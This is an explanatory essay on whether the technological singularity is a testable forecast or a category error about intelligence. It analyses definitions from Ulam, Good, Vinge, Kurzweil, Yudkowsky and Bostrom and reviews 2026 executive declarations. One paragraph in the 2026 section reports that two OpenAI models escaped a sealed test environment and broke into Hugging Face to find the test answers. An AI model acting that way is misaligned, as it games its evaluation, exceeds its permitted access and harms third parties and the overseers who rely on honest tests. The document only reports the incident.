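# Is the singularity a meaningful forecast or a category error about intelligence?

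## What "the singularity" and "superintelligence" have meant

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by minds far more intelligent than any human. These minds might be machines or people altered by technology, and their intelligence is usually called superintelligence. Forecasts of a singularity go back to the 1950s, and in 2026 several technology executives announced that it had already begun.

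Some critics of the forecast say it is false, because machines will never get as clever as it predicts or progress will level off first. Others say it makes a category error, which means ascribing to a thing a property that things of its kind can neither have nor lack. In their view, intelligence is not the kind of thing that can rise without limit along one scale. Both complaints are hard to assess without knowing which forecast the speaker has in mind, and writers have used the word "singularity" for at least four.

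### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" seems to have entered the subject through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, one of the founders of computing and game theory, about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as people know them. Later writers tend to quote this as von Neumann's own sentence, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and he did not say which of them chose the word. Just before this passage, Ulam reported von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The earliest version of the idea therefore describes an acceleration and a break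 without giving a cause or a date, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.

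That date was wrong, and "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine might not set off an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement. How much each improvement helps with the next is an empirical question that Good's definition does not settle.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician in San Diego who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first in print on the subject. He made the full argument ten years later in a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, 1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly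 afterwards. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that user and machine count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge expected a break because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection can only try things out in the world itself, while humans can run the trial in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge read the remark in Ulam's obituary as being about ordinary progress, whereas he held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." He also drew a consequence that Good had not pursued, that people cannot foresee events past the Singularity because minds greater than theirs will be driving them. This limit is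 called the prediction horizon. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers, whose job was to extrapolate, already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if it never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further gains, and nothing would ever "wake up."

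The best-known version of the singularity comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In his 2005 best-seller, *The Singularity Is Near*, he extrapolated the growth of information technology and argued that before mid-century its growth rates would be "so steep as to appear essentially vertical". He dates the singularity to 2045. He added that the growth rates would remain finite, and that the rupture in history is how things will look to "unenhanced biological humanity". Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, and those who do would presumably notice no rupture.

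The magazine article *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that human existence "will be irreversibly altered". A LessWrong post, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, found the book's nearly identical wording vaguer than earlier uses of the term. The criticism is fair, because farming and the steam engine also altered human existence irreversibly. Only the speed of change would set the singularity apart, and the definition gives no figure for it.

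The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that, for anything that grows exponentially, the moment at which it seems to shoot up to infinity is always "just about now". This is because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. Moving *k* years along the curve 2^*t* only multiplies its height by a constant: 2^(*t*+*k*) = 2^*k* × 2^*t*. Redrawing the graph with a larger range on the vertical axis moves the bend that Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve" to a later year. An exponential trend may still make society very strange by 2045, but the shape of the curve does not single out that date or any other.

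### Three schools

By 2007, people were mixing up the different versions of the singularity in popular discussion, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the versions into three schools and separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
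|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Nobody can know what a mind smarter than their own would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
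| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. Suppose a forecaster uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to predict how fast computers will be in 2099, long after she expects machines to overtake people. She accepts the strong form of accelerating change. But she rejects the event horizon, because she claims to know what a world run by smarter minds will have achieved. She also rejects the intelligence explosion, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would be unlikely to improve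 chips at the pace human engineers did.

The advocates are less strict than the schools. After describing his opaque wall, Vinge guessed at what lay behind it. He thought human extinction was possible, and he expected that there would still be niches for machines of roughly human ability. An argument against the claim that the future beyond the wall is "absolutely unpredictable" therefore does not by itself refute Vinge.

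Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, though the 1958 obituary had used it earlier. His objection to definitions that come without an argument is stronger. The Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. There may well be such a time, but nothing of interest follows from the definition, and Yudkowsky would not count it as a thesis.

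### The search for a common definition

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against, the philosophers and computer scientists Eden, Moor and colleagues tried to establish what all accounts of the singularity share. They conceded at the outset that writers disagree about its causes, consequences and date. Writers also disagree about whether it is an event or a period, and whether there have been others. This lack of consensus, they wrote, "casts doubt whether the notion of singularity is at all coherent". They had sent their contributors fifteen questions, starting with what exactly the hypothesis claims and whether anything could refute it.

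An earlier definition proposed that every account of the singularity combines acceleration with discontinuity. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) held that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He explained in a footnote that the earlier definition had left superintelligence implied.

Definitions of the singularity fit Eden's components only loosely. Ulam's sentence, which Eden calls the canonical definition, doesn't mention superintelligence. Kurzweil's discontinuity is only apparent, because the underlying curve is steep but unbroken. Acceleration is the most troublesome component because Eden's examples involve different quantities: computations per second per dollar, the total output of an economy, the energy flowing through each gram of a system, the spacing of milestones in evolution, and intelligence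 itself. Any of these can speed up while another stalls. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad fixes this by making the quantity a separate component. On his account, a singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity that grows, that its growth will accelerate, and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

Some people also accept only some of these components. Eden reports that the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, arguing that the arrival of superintelligent machines need not matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier leaps in complexity. Eden also complains that "singularity" refers to two opposite prospects, one in which machines may destroy humanity and another in which people have enhanced themselves to be free of disease and ageing.

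Some writers have stopped using the word "singularity". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) avoided it because they did not want to defend other claims that readers associate with it. They offered three propositions instead: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit them enormously. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers no longer use "singularity" much.

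### "Superintelligence"

Without the term "singularity", the question depends more on the meaning of "superintelligence", for which the standard definition is Nick Bostrom's. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote of machines with general intellectual capabilities "far outstripping those of humans". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined a superintelligence more fully as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

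Good's definition is stricter. His machine must beat every person at every intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid all physicists and engineers but wrote worse sonnets than the best poet would not qualify. Yet his argument for an intelligence explosion requires superiority only in designing machines, so a machine could set off the explosion without meeting his definition. Good also did not list the intellectual activities. Proving theorems is surely one, but it is unclear whether he would have counted calming a frightened child, which also takes intelligence. He thought the computers of his own day were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative.

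Bostrom's definition requires superiority in only "virtually all" domains, so a machine could qualify even if it wrote poor sonnets. But applying the definition requires counting domains, and there is no agreed way to do that. Chess might be one domain, or openings and endgames might be two. "Of interest" leaves open whose interest matters. "Greatly" requires a unit for measuring the machine's lead. Chess has a rating scale for this, but moral philosophy does not. The definition also doesn't specify whether the human standard is an ordinary person, the best specialist in each field or a whole research institute.

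"Superintelligence" is still a useful word despite these gaps in its definition, as many vague words are. A machine might be so far ahead of humans that it would qualify however we counted domains. But a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a given year has all the same gaps, so two honest judges could look at the same machine in that year and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

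### Two borrowed images

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, which use it differently. In mathematics, a function has a singularity at a point where it stops behaving normally, often because it grows without bound. The function 1/(10 − *t*) equals 1 when *t* is 9 and 100 when *t* is 9.99, and it is undefined at 10. If *t* counts years, the function grows without bound as a finite date approaches, which is called a finite-time singularity. An exponential function, by contrast, has a finite value at every date. In 1909, decades before anyone spoke of a technological singularity, the American writer Henry Adams drew history as a curve with a finite-time singularity. Eden and colleagues recount that his formulae put the end point at about 2025.

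Ulam's phrase was more specific, an *essential* singularity. In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, this is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. For example, *e*^(1/*z*) has one at zero, because it grows without limit as *z* approaches zero from the positive side but shrinks towards zero from the negative side. On the next page, Ulam described von Neumann's way of projecting history forwards as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, which cannot pass through a singularity. A remark in conversation may not have been meant so precisely. If it was, the two mathematicians had in mind a failure of extrapolation, which is closer to Vinge's wall than to infinite growth.

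According to general relativity, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, where density becomes infinite. Physicists commonly take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. No light escapes from inside the event horizon, the boundary around the centre, so nobody outside can observe what happens within it. Eden and colleagues think the technological term owes more to black holes than to mathematics. They compare the centre to the idea that IQ and similar measures become meaningless for superintelligent minds, and the horizon to the idea that nobody can foresee what such minds will do.

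Vinge's prediction horizon is the event horizon idea, although in his *Omni* piece he had compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. Replying to Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) said that his metaphor was also the event horizon and not a point of infinity, which is more surprising because his case rests on growth curves. He added that seeing past the horizon is difficult rather than impossible. Good instead described an explosion, which Yudkowsky later spelled out as a nuclear chain reaction.

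The comparison to an event horizon can mislead, because a black hole hides its interior from every outside observer, however intelligent. Vinge claimed only that less intelligent minds can't foresee a future shaped by more intelligent ones, and he had to argue for that claim separately because the physics of black holes doesn't support it.

Different meanings of "the singularity" are open to different objections. Showing that no physical quantity can become infinite would refute the finite-time singularity, but not Vinge's claim, which is about what people can foresee. Vinge would be wrong if people could foresee a good deal about minds greater than their own, but Good's intelligence explosion could still happen. Denying that "greater mind" has any clear meaning challenges both Vinge and Good, though perhaps not a forecast about computations per dollar. Which of these claims could the facts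 make true or false, and which are too vague to be either?

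## When a claim is a category error, when it is vague, and when it is a forecast

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the charge of category error famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He imagined a visitor to Oxford who tours the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, then asks where the university is. The university is only the organization of what he has already seen, but he thinks it is another building that the tour left out.

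Ryle thought people make the same mistake about minds. They watch someone argue, joke and play chess, and then look for a further thing that produces these performances. He also noticed that one word can be used in several kinds of claim. The tide, hopes and the average age of death can all be rising, but anyone who announced that three things were rising would be making a poor joke. Critics of the singularity suspect that forecasters have read "machine intelligence is rising" like "the tide is rising", when it is more like "hopes are rising".

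A category error differs from a falsehood in what follows from denying it. If the library is not north of the chapel, it is somewhere else. But the university, as the visitor imagines it, is not anywhere, so no survey of the grounds will find it. Adding detail doesn't help, because "forty metres north of the chapel" is just as confused as "north of the chapel". As a rough test, a claim is not a category error if more detail would make it checkable.

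### Category errors and four other faults

The singularity claim most open to Ryle's charge of category error is that machine intelligence will pass the human level and keep rising without limit. If "intelligence" names many separate skills, there may be no single level for machines to pass. Kelly makes this charge when he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless. Whether the charge is right depends on whether one mind can be generally more intelligent than another.

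Vagueness is a different fault. A vague word has clear cases and borderline ones, with no sharp line between them. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* reported that in May 2026 Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, said humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". Real foothills are vague in this way. The summit and the plain are clearly outside them, but there is no exact point where they begin. A surveyor could remove the vagueness by choosing a contour line as the boundary. The choice would be arbitrary, but anyone could then check whether a given house stood in the foothills.

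Sometimes the problem is that a claim refers to a number that does not exist. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas, curves of the same family as 1/(10 − *t*), to several series, including a count of research papers about "emergence" in AI. The fit reaches infinity on a Tuesday in 2034, so the curve has no value on that day and gives no number of papers. Pedersen does not expect infinitely many papers and treats the date as the point where the model breaks down. The series for the coding assistant Copilot has only two data points. A hyperbola with two adjustable constants can pass through both whatever date it reaches infinity, so that series is no evidence for 2034.

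A claim can also rest on an unstated assumption that is false. The philosophers' usual example is "the present king of France is bald", which assumes that France has a king. "Progress will turn the knee of the curve in 2045" has the same fault if progress is exponential, because an exponential curve has no knee. A false presupposition is less serious than a category error, because some curves do have knees, such as one whose growth rate suddenly jumps. A comment on Kelly's site argues that the real question was always whether new forms of coordination would emerge and reorganize everything below them, not how fast progress would be.

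Other singularity claims are false, such as Vinge's 1993 prediction of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Although "greater than human" is vague, the prediction still failed, because in 2023 even the executives who now announce the singularity thought it was yet to come. As late as June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", according to Fortune (2025).

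### What a forecast needs

A checkable forecast needs a quantity, a threshold, a date and a rule for deciding whether the quantity crossed the threshold in time. A forecaster who is unsure should add a probability. A probability without a date is not enough, because the event could always come later.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, came fairly close to a testable forecast at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He said there might be AI "smarter than any human" by the end of the year, or by the end of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). He gave a date and something like a threshold, but no rule for deciding whether it had been met. It is unclear whether a program that outdid every mathematician but could not plan a children's party would count, and Musk did not say who would judge.

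The other versions of the singularity have similar gaps. The table uses a 1960 forecast for the finite-time version. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population going back to the year 1, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026.

| Version | Quantity | Threshold | Date or probability | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Machines' ability at every intellectual activity | "Far surpass" the cleverest person | First such machine more likely than not before 2000 | None |
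| Prediction horizon (Vinge) | How well people can foresee events | None | Superhuman minds between 2005 and 2030 | None |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Growth rates of information technology | Steep enough to look vertical | 2045 | None |
| Superintelligence (Musk) | Smartness | Any human | End of 2027 at the latest | None |
| Finite-time singularity (von Foerster) | World population | Infinity | November 2026 | Count people |

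Only von Foerster's forecast is complete, and it is false. Earth had a little over eight billion people in November 2026. Kurzweil's forecast looks nearly complete, but it relies on a curve looking vertical, which depends on how someone draws the graph.

Some recent forecasts do better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be capable of automating all white-collar work before 2028, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). This forecast has a quantity (the share of white-collar work that AI can do), a threshold (all of it) and a date. But the range makes it hard to score. A common method is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast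 of 35 per cent scores 0.42 and one of 65 per cent scores 0.12. If it does not happen, the scores are reversed. A forecaster who gives both numbers can point to the better one afterwards, although if the range records a disagreement among several people, a judge could score each of them. It is also unclear how anyone would establish that AI could do a job that no employer had given it.

A rule for settling a forecast can be easy to apply and still measure the wrong thing. In July 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 per cent chance of announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the year, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Singularity*. AGI is usually taken to mean AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Anyone can check for an announcement, but that doesn't establish whether a company has AGI, because it could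 announce AGI wrongly or keep it secret.

Hassabis has proposed a criterion for AGI that applies to the machine itself. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* describes his "Einstein test", in which a model with no knowledge from after 1901 has to reach the discoveries that Einstein published in 1905. Physicists could probably agree on the result, provided no later physics had leaked into the training data. A pass would be impressive evidence of ability in physics, but weaker evidence of ability in other fields. A failure would show little, since nearly every human would fail too.

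### Vinge and Hanson in 1998

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to make the idea of the singularity more precise by asking the Extropians' email list to discuss only Vinge's version. The fifteen emails by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) are a selection from that discussion. Hanson began by restating Vinge's idea as a testable claim that progress speeds up as the processors that drive it get faster. He then gave two reasons to doubt the claim, using economic growth to measure progress. Growth had sped up greatly over about a hundred thousand years, until about a century before he wrote, although human brains ran no faster. In the century since then, computers had become far faster with little effect on growth.

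Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter. He also thought growth might become the wrong measure if laboratories produced ideas faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could use.

Vinge then reduced his position to two claims: a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and progress after that would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He said this left the form of the world afterwards entirely open. He ranked some scenarios, putting a very fast takeoff through finely distributed computer systems first and no singularity at all second, but he gave no probabilities and called betting on the matter foolish.

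"O.K. Uncle," Hanson replied. He now thought Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast the changes would follow, but in Hanson's view these were not part of the concept, and Vinge would not defend them.

Hanson complains that Vinge's claim lacks detail, which does not show that it is a category error. Superhumans might or might not bring big changes, so it makes sense to deny that they would. Hanson had already argued against one version of the claim with evidence from economic history, which would have been pointless if the claim were a category error. Vinge could have made the claim less vague by predicting, for example, that experts would do measurably worse at foreseeing the next decade's inventions than they had in earlier decades. The word "superhumans",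 on which both of Vinge's points depend, might still involve a category error, but Hanson did not question it.

His summary was also slightly unfair, because "less understandable" adds something to "big changes". A vaccine, for example, can change the world and still be easy to understand.

Vinge's list of outcomes is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to test his claim. Besides a hard takeoff and a soft one, it includes a case in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". If a singularity can go unrecognized, its apparent absence is not evidence that it hasn't happened. For planning, it still makes sense to group the two possibilities, because nobody can respond to an event that nobody notices.

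Two other members of the list denied that a singularity was on its way. Damien Sullivan argued that it had already happened, because firms and markets were superhuman minds. Michael Lorrey argued that it never would, because it was a horizon that moved away as people became more intelligent. Vinge partly agreed with Lorrey, saying that anyone who became more than human would see it as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, or even from goldfish to human. He also doubted that someone who went through such a change would still be the same person, as it seems odd to call a child an enhanced embryo. So whether a singularity has taken place may depend on the observer. That doesn't make the claim malformed, since "the shop is nearby" also depends on where the speaker is, but the forecaster has to say whose point of view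 counts.

### A trilemma about the concept

Some critics would rather abandon the concept than repair it. One argument for doing so is a trilemma, which offers believers three options and finds a cost in each:

1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all.
2. If the sense is literal, a singularity is an artefact of mathematics, which turns up in theories but probably never in nature.
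3. If the sense is metaphorical, the data do not settle whether the forecast is right.
4. If the concept has no sense, then it is meaningless to say that a singularity is likely soon or that people should act now to make it go well.

If the argument's premises are true, every singularity claim has at least one of these three faults. But that isn't enough to justify the recommendation to drop the concept, because a claim that data fail to settle must still be meaningful.

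The literal option covers the finite-time singularity. In a simple model of water spiralling down a drain, the water's speed is a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so halving the distance doubles the speed, and at the centre the speed is infinite. Real water never moves infinitely fast, but it does move much faster near the drain than at the edge. A forecaster can likewise use a hyperbola to predict a very steep rise and stop using it before it reaches infinity. Such a forecast is literal and finite, and it may be true.

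Premise 3 is right about the data. Early data cannot show whether progress is following an exponential curve or the usual alternative, a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. The logistic formula is *L*/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))), where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *m* is the date at which the curve reaches half of *L*. Long before *m*, this is almost the same as the exponential curve *L* × *e*^(*k*(*t* − *m*)). When the logistic curve reaches one per cent of its ceiling, the exponential is only about one per cent higher. By the time the logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high.

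This makes the forecast uncertain, as forecasts usually are. Levelling off would not refute it either, because the outcome depends on where the ceiling is. If machines stopped improving when they were far better than the best human engineers, both Good and Vinge could still be right, because neither of their arguments requires growth to stay exponential forever.

Premise 4 is true but gives no reason to think the concept *is* nonsense. The argument relies on falsifiability for that, the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that some possible observation could refute a scientific hypothesis. Popper proposed it as a test of whether a claim is scientific and did not think claims that failed it were meaningless. Census figures refuted von Foerster's forecast, so it passes the test anyway.

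The first premise is the weakest, because a word can begin as a metaphor and later label a literal claim. "Virus" was a metaphor when people first applied it to computers, but "this laptop has a virus" is now literally true or false. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" in his argument about machines that design machines, so banning "singularity" would not affect his claim. The trilemma gives a reason to say which claim one means, but Muehlhauser and Salamon had already arrived at that policy without a trilemma.

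### The declarations of 2026

Altman wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon". On 25 July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless*. Four days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that mentioned the break-in.

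The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. Journalists defined it for them, but in different ways. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, described a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up.

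Hassabis told Semafor that the singularity "means the era that we're in". By that definition, the claim that we are in the singularity is true, but it would also have been true in 1950. He probably meant more than that, since "foothills" suggests that something larger is still to come. According to La Gaceta, he expects full AGI within a few years but does not expect superintelligence to arrive on a single day.

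Self-improvement also makes the claim true on a weak reading. In November 2026 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on some benchmarks as a year before, and The Business Times attributed this to AI's growing help in building them. But Sullivan had pointed out in 1998 that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next. If any help counts, the singularity is decades old. If machines must improve themselves in a runaway cycle beyond human control, there is no evidence that it has begun, as the technology executive Robert Szczerba argued in a passage quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

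Several other definitions make the claim false. Kurzweil's version fails because people have not merged with computers. To test Good's, Marcus took ten feats from a bet he had made, which AI as good as the best humans should manage, and counted at most two that current systems can do. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a task from their human testers, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

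Marcus can consistently say both that nobody has defined the term and that the claim is false, because a claim that is false on every reasonable definition is false whichever one the speaker had in mind. But this argument only works if his list of definitions is complete, and he left out Hassabis's.

His treatment of control is less convincing. He says that people could still shut AI off and that mainly greed stops them. Some would call that being in control and others would not, even if they agreed on every fact about the machines and the companies. If the definition depends on "human control", the claim is undecidable until someone says what control requires. Kahn's "faster than humans can keep up" has the same problem, because a schoolteacher may have lost track of AI years ago while a specialist still follows it.

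Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, say Altman is wrong. The Week also quotes them as saying that the question of whether humans or AI are more intelligent "does not compute", because there is no single ladder that both are climbing. This second objection alleges a category error, and it is hard to reconcile with the first. If there is no ladder, saying that machines are still below us is as confused as saying that they have climbed past us.

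Bostrom gave a reason why the question might stay open. He told Business Insider, in remarks that The Week reprinted, that humanity might pass into the singularity the way a person falls into a large black hole, crossing the event horizon without noticing and then never being able to return. Physicists, however, can calculate where the horizon lies from the black hole's mass (about three kilometres from the centre, for the mass of the Sun), so a traveller who knew the mass and her own position could work out that she had crossed it. Nobody has a formula for the point of no return in AI, so the same observations fit both the claim that we have crossed it and the claim that we have not crossed it yet.

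The argument resumed in November. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers made more than 160 years ago. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He did not say which model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours.

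Each of them argued from one or two domains, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers "virtually all" domains. Mathematicians were still checking the proof in late November. They can settle whether it is right, but not how many such results would amount to superintelligence, because there is no rule for deciding that. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, added other results from the same week, including rival proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory. He argued that the singularity now looks less like a forecast than a description of the present. A description of the present doesn't need a predicted date, but it needs a threshold for what counts as the singularity, just as a forecast does.

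Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew another conclusion from the claimed proof. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports his view that models already have the intelligence to surpass people by a wide margin in any field. He says they still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation." This is close to the mistake Ryle described, because Ryle held that intelligence is not a further ingredient behind knowing how to do things. A surgeon's intelligence is in how she operates. Someone who sets the know-how aside and still expects to find the intelligence is like the visitor who has seen the colleges and asks where the university is. Wang may have meant something plainer, that models now solve unfamiliar problems better than specialists do but lack information about particular jobs. That claim contains no category error, and an employer could test it by giving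 a model the missing information and checking whether it can then do the work.

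## Can one mind be more intelligent than another in general?

Kelly's charge that "smarter than humans" is meaningless comes from *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay he published on his website, The Technium, in 2017. He listed five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and answered them with five claims of his own:

1. Intelligence has more than one dimension, so it is meaningless to call anything smarter than humans.
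2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either.
3. Cost will limit how closely anyone can reproduce human thinking in another material.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Progress depends on more than intelligence.

Of Kelly's claims, only the one about dimensions implies that the forecast is malformed. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right on every other count. It would only have to outperform people, which doesn't require being human-like or unlimited.

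Kelly thinks every mind is a bundle of strengths and weaknesses. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no human could manage, but it is hopeless at most of what people care about. Kelly contrasts this with the way people picture intelligence, as a single scale like loudness in decibels, with a small animal near the quiet end, a genius further along and a superintelligence far beyond. If there were such a scale, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, but nobody has a measurement that would do it. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, calls the view he criticizes "false reification", the belief that intelligence functions like a thing, which is close to what Ryle's visitor believed about the university.

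In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that a mind's abilities do not add up to a single score. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Giving a mind one number would require dividing thinking into types of task, deciding how much each type matters, measuring performance and combining the results, and there are many reasonable ways to do each of these. If one scoring model gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few humans would commit, sometimes in the same domain.

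In an article the University of Sydney republished as *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Riemer and Peter add that humans and machines differ in kind. People have bodies and needs, and they learn continuously by acting in the world. A language model has none of this, and between prompts it is "just a static mathematical object". But things that differ in kind can still be compared. For example, a crane lifts more than a weightlifter, though the two work on different principles.

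Some argue that superintelligence is ill-defined because intelligence consists of many abilities, many abilities have no single ranking, and so "more intelligent than humans" has no meaning. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is the weak point, because "no single ranking" could mean either that some pairs of minds cannot be ranked or that no pair can, and the conclusion follows only from the latter.

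*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated 1 April, argues that no machine could be larger than a person. It says that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and that predictions of larger machines are "not even wrong" because the people who make them have no particular measure in mind. But a container ship is larger than a person on every one of these measures, so we can call it larger without choosing one. Size is an easy case, because things that are much longer than a person are usually heavier too. Abilities might not be so closely correlated.

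### Four tasks

Suppose intelligence consisted of just four tasks, each with a score out of ten.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Plain average | Average if task 4 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| System C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

System C dominates humans, meaning it does at least as well at every task and better at some. It scores 7 on all four tasks and humans score 6, so its weighted average is higher whatever weights are chosen.

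B and C are harder to rank. B wins on the plain average, but C wins if the fourth task counts double. If the fourth task has a share *w* of the total weight, B's average is 9(1 − *w*) + 3*w*, or 9 − 6*w*, which is above 7 only when *w* is less than a third. C can also win when all four tasks count equally, if the scores are combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fourth root. This penalizes low scores more heavily, giving B about 6.8 and C exactly 7.

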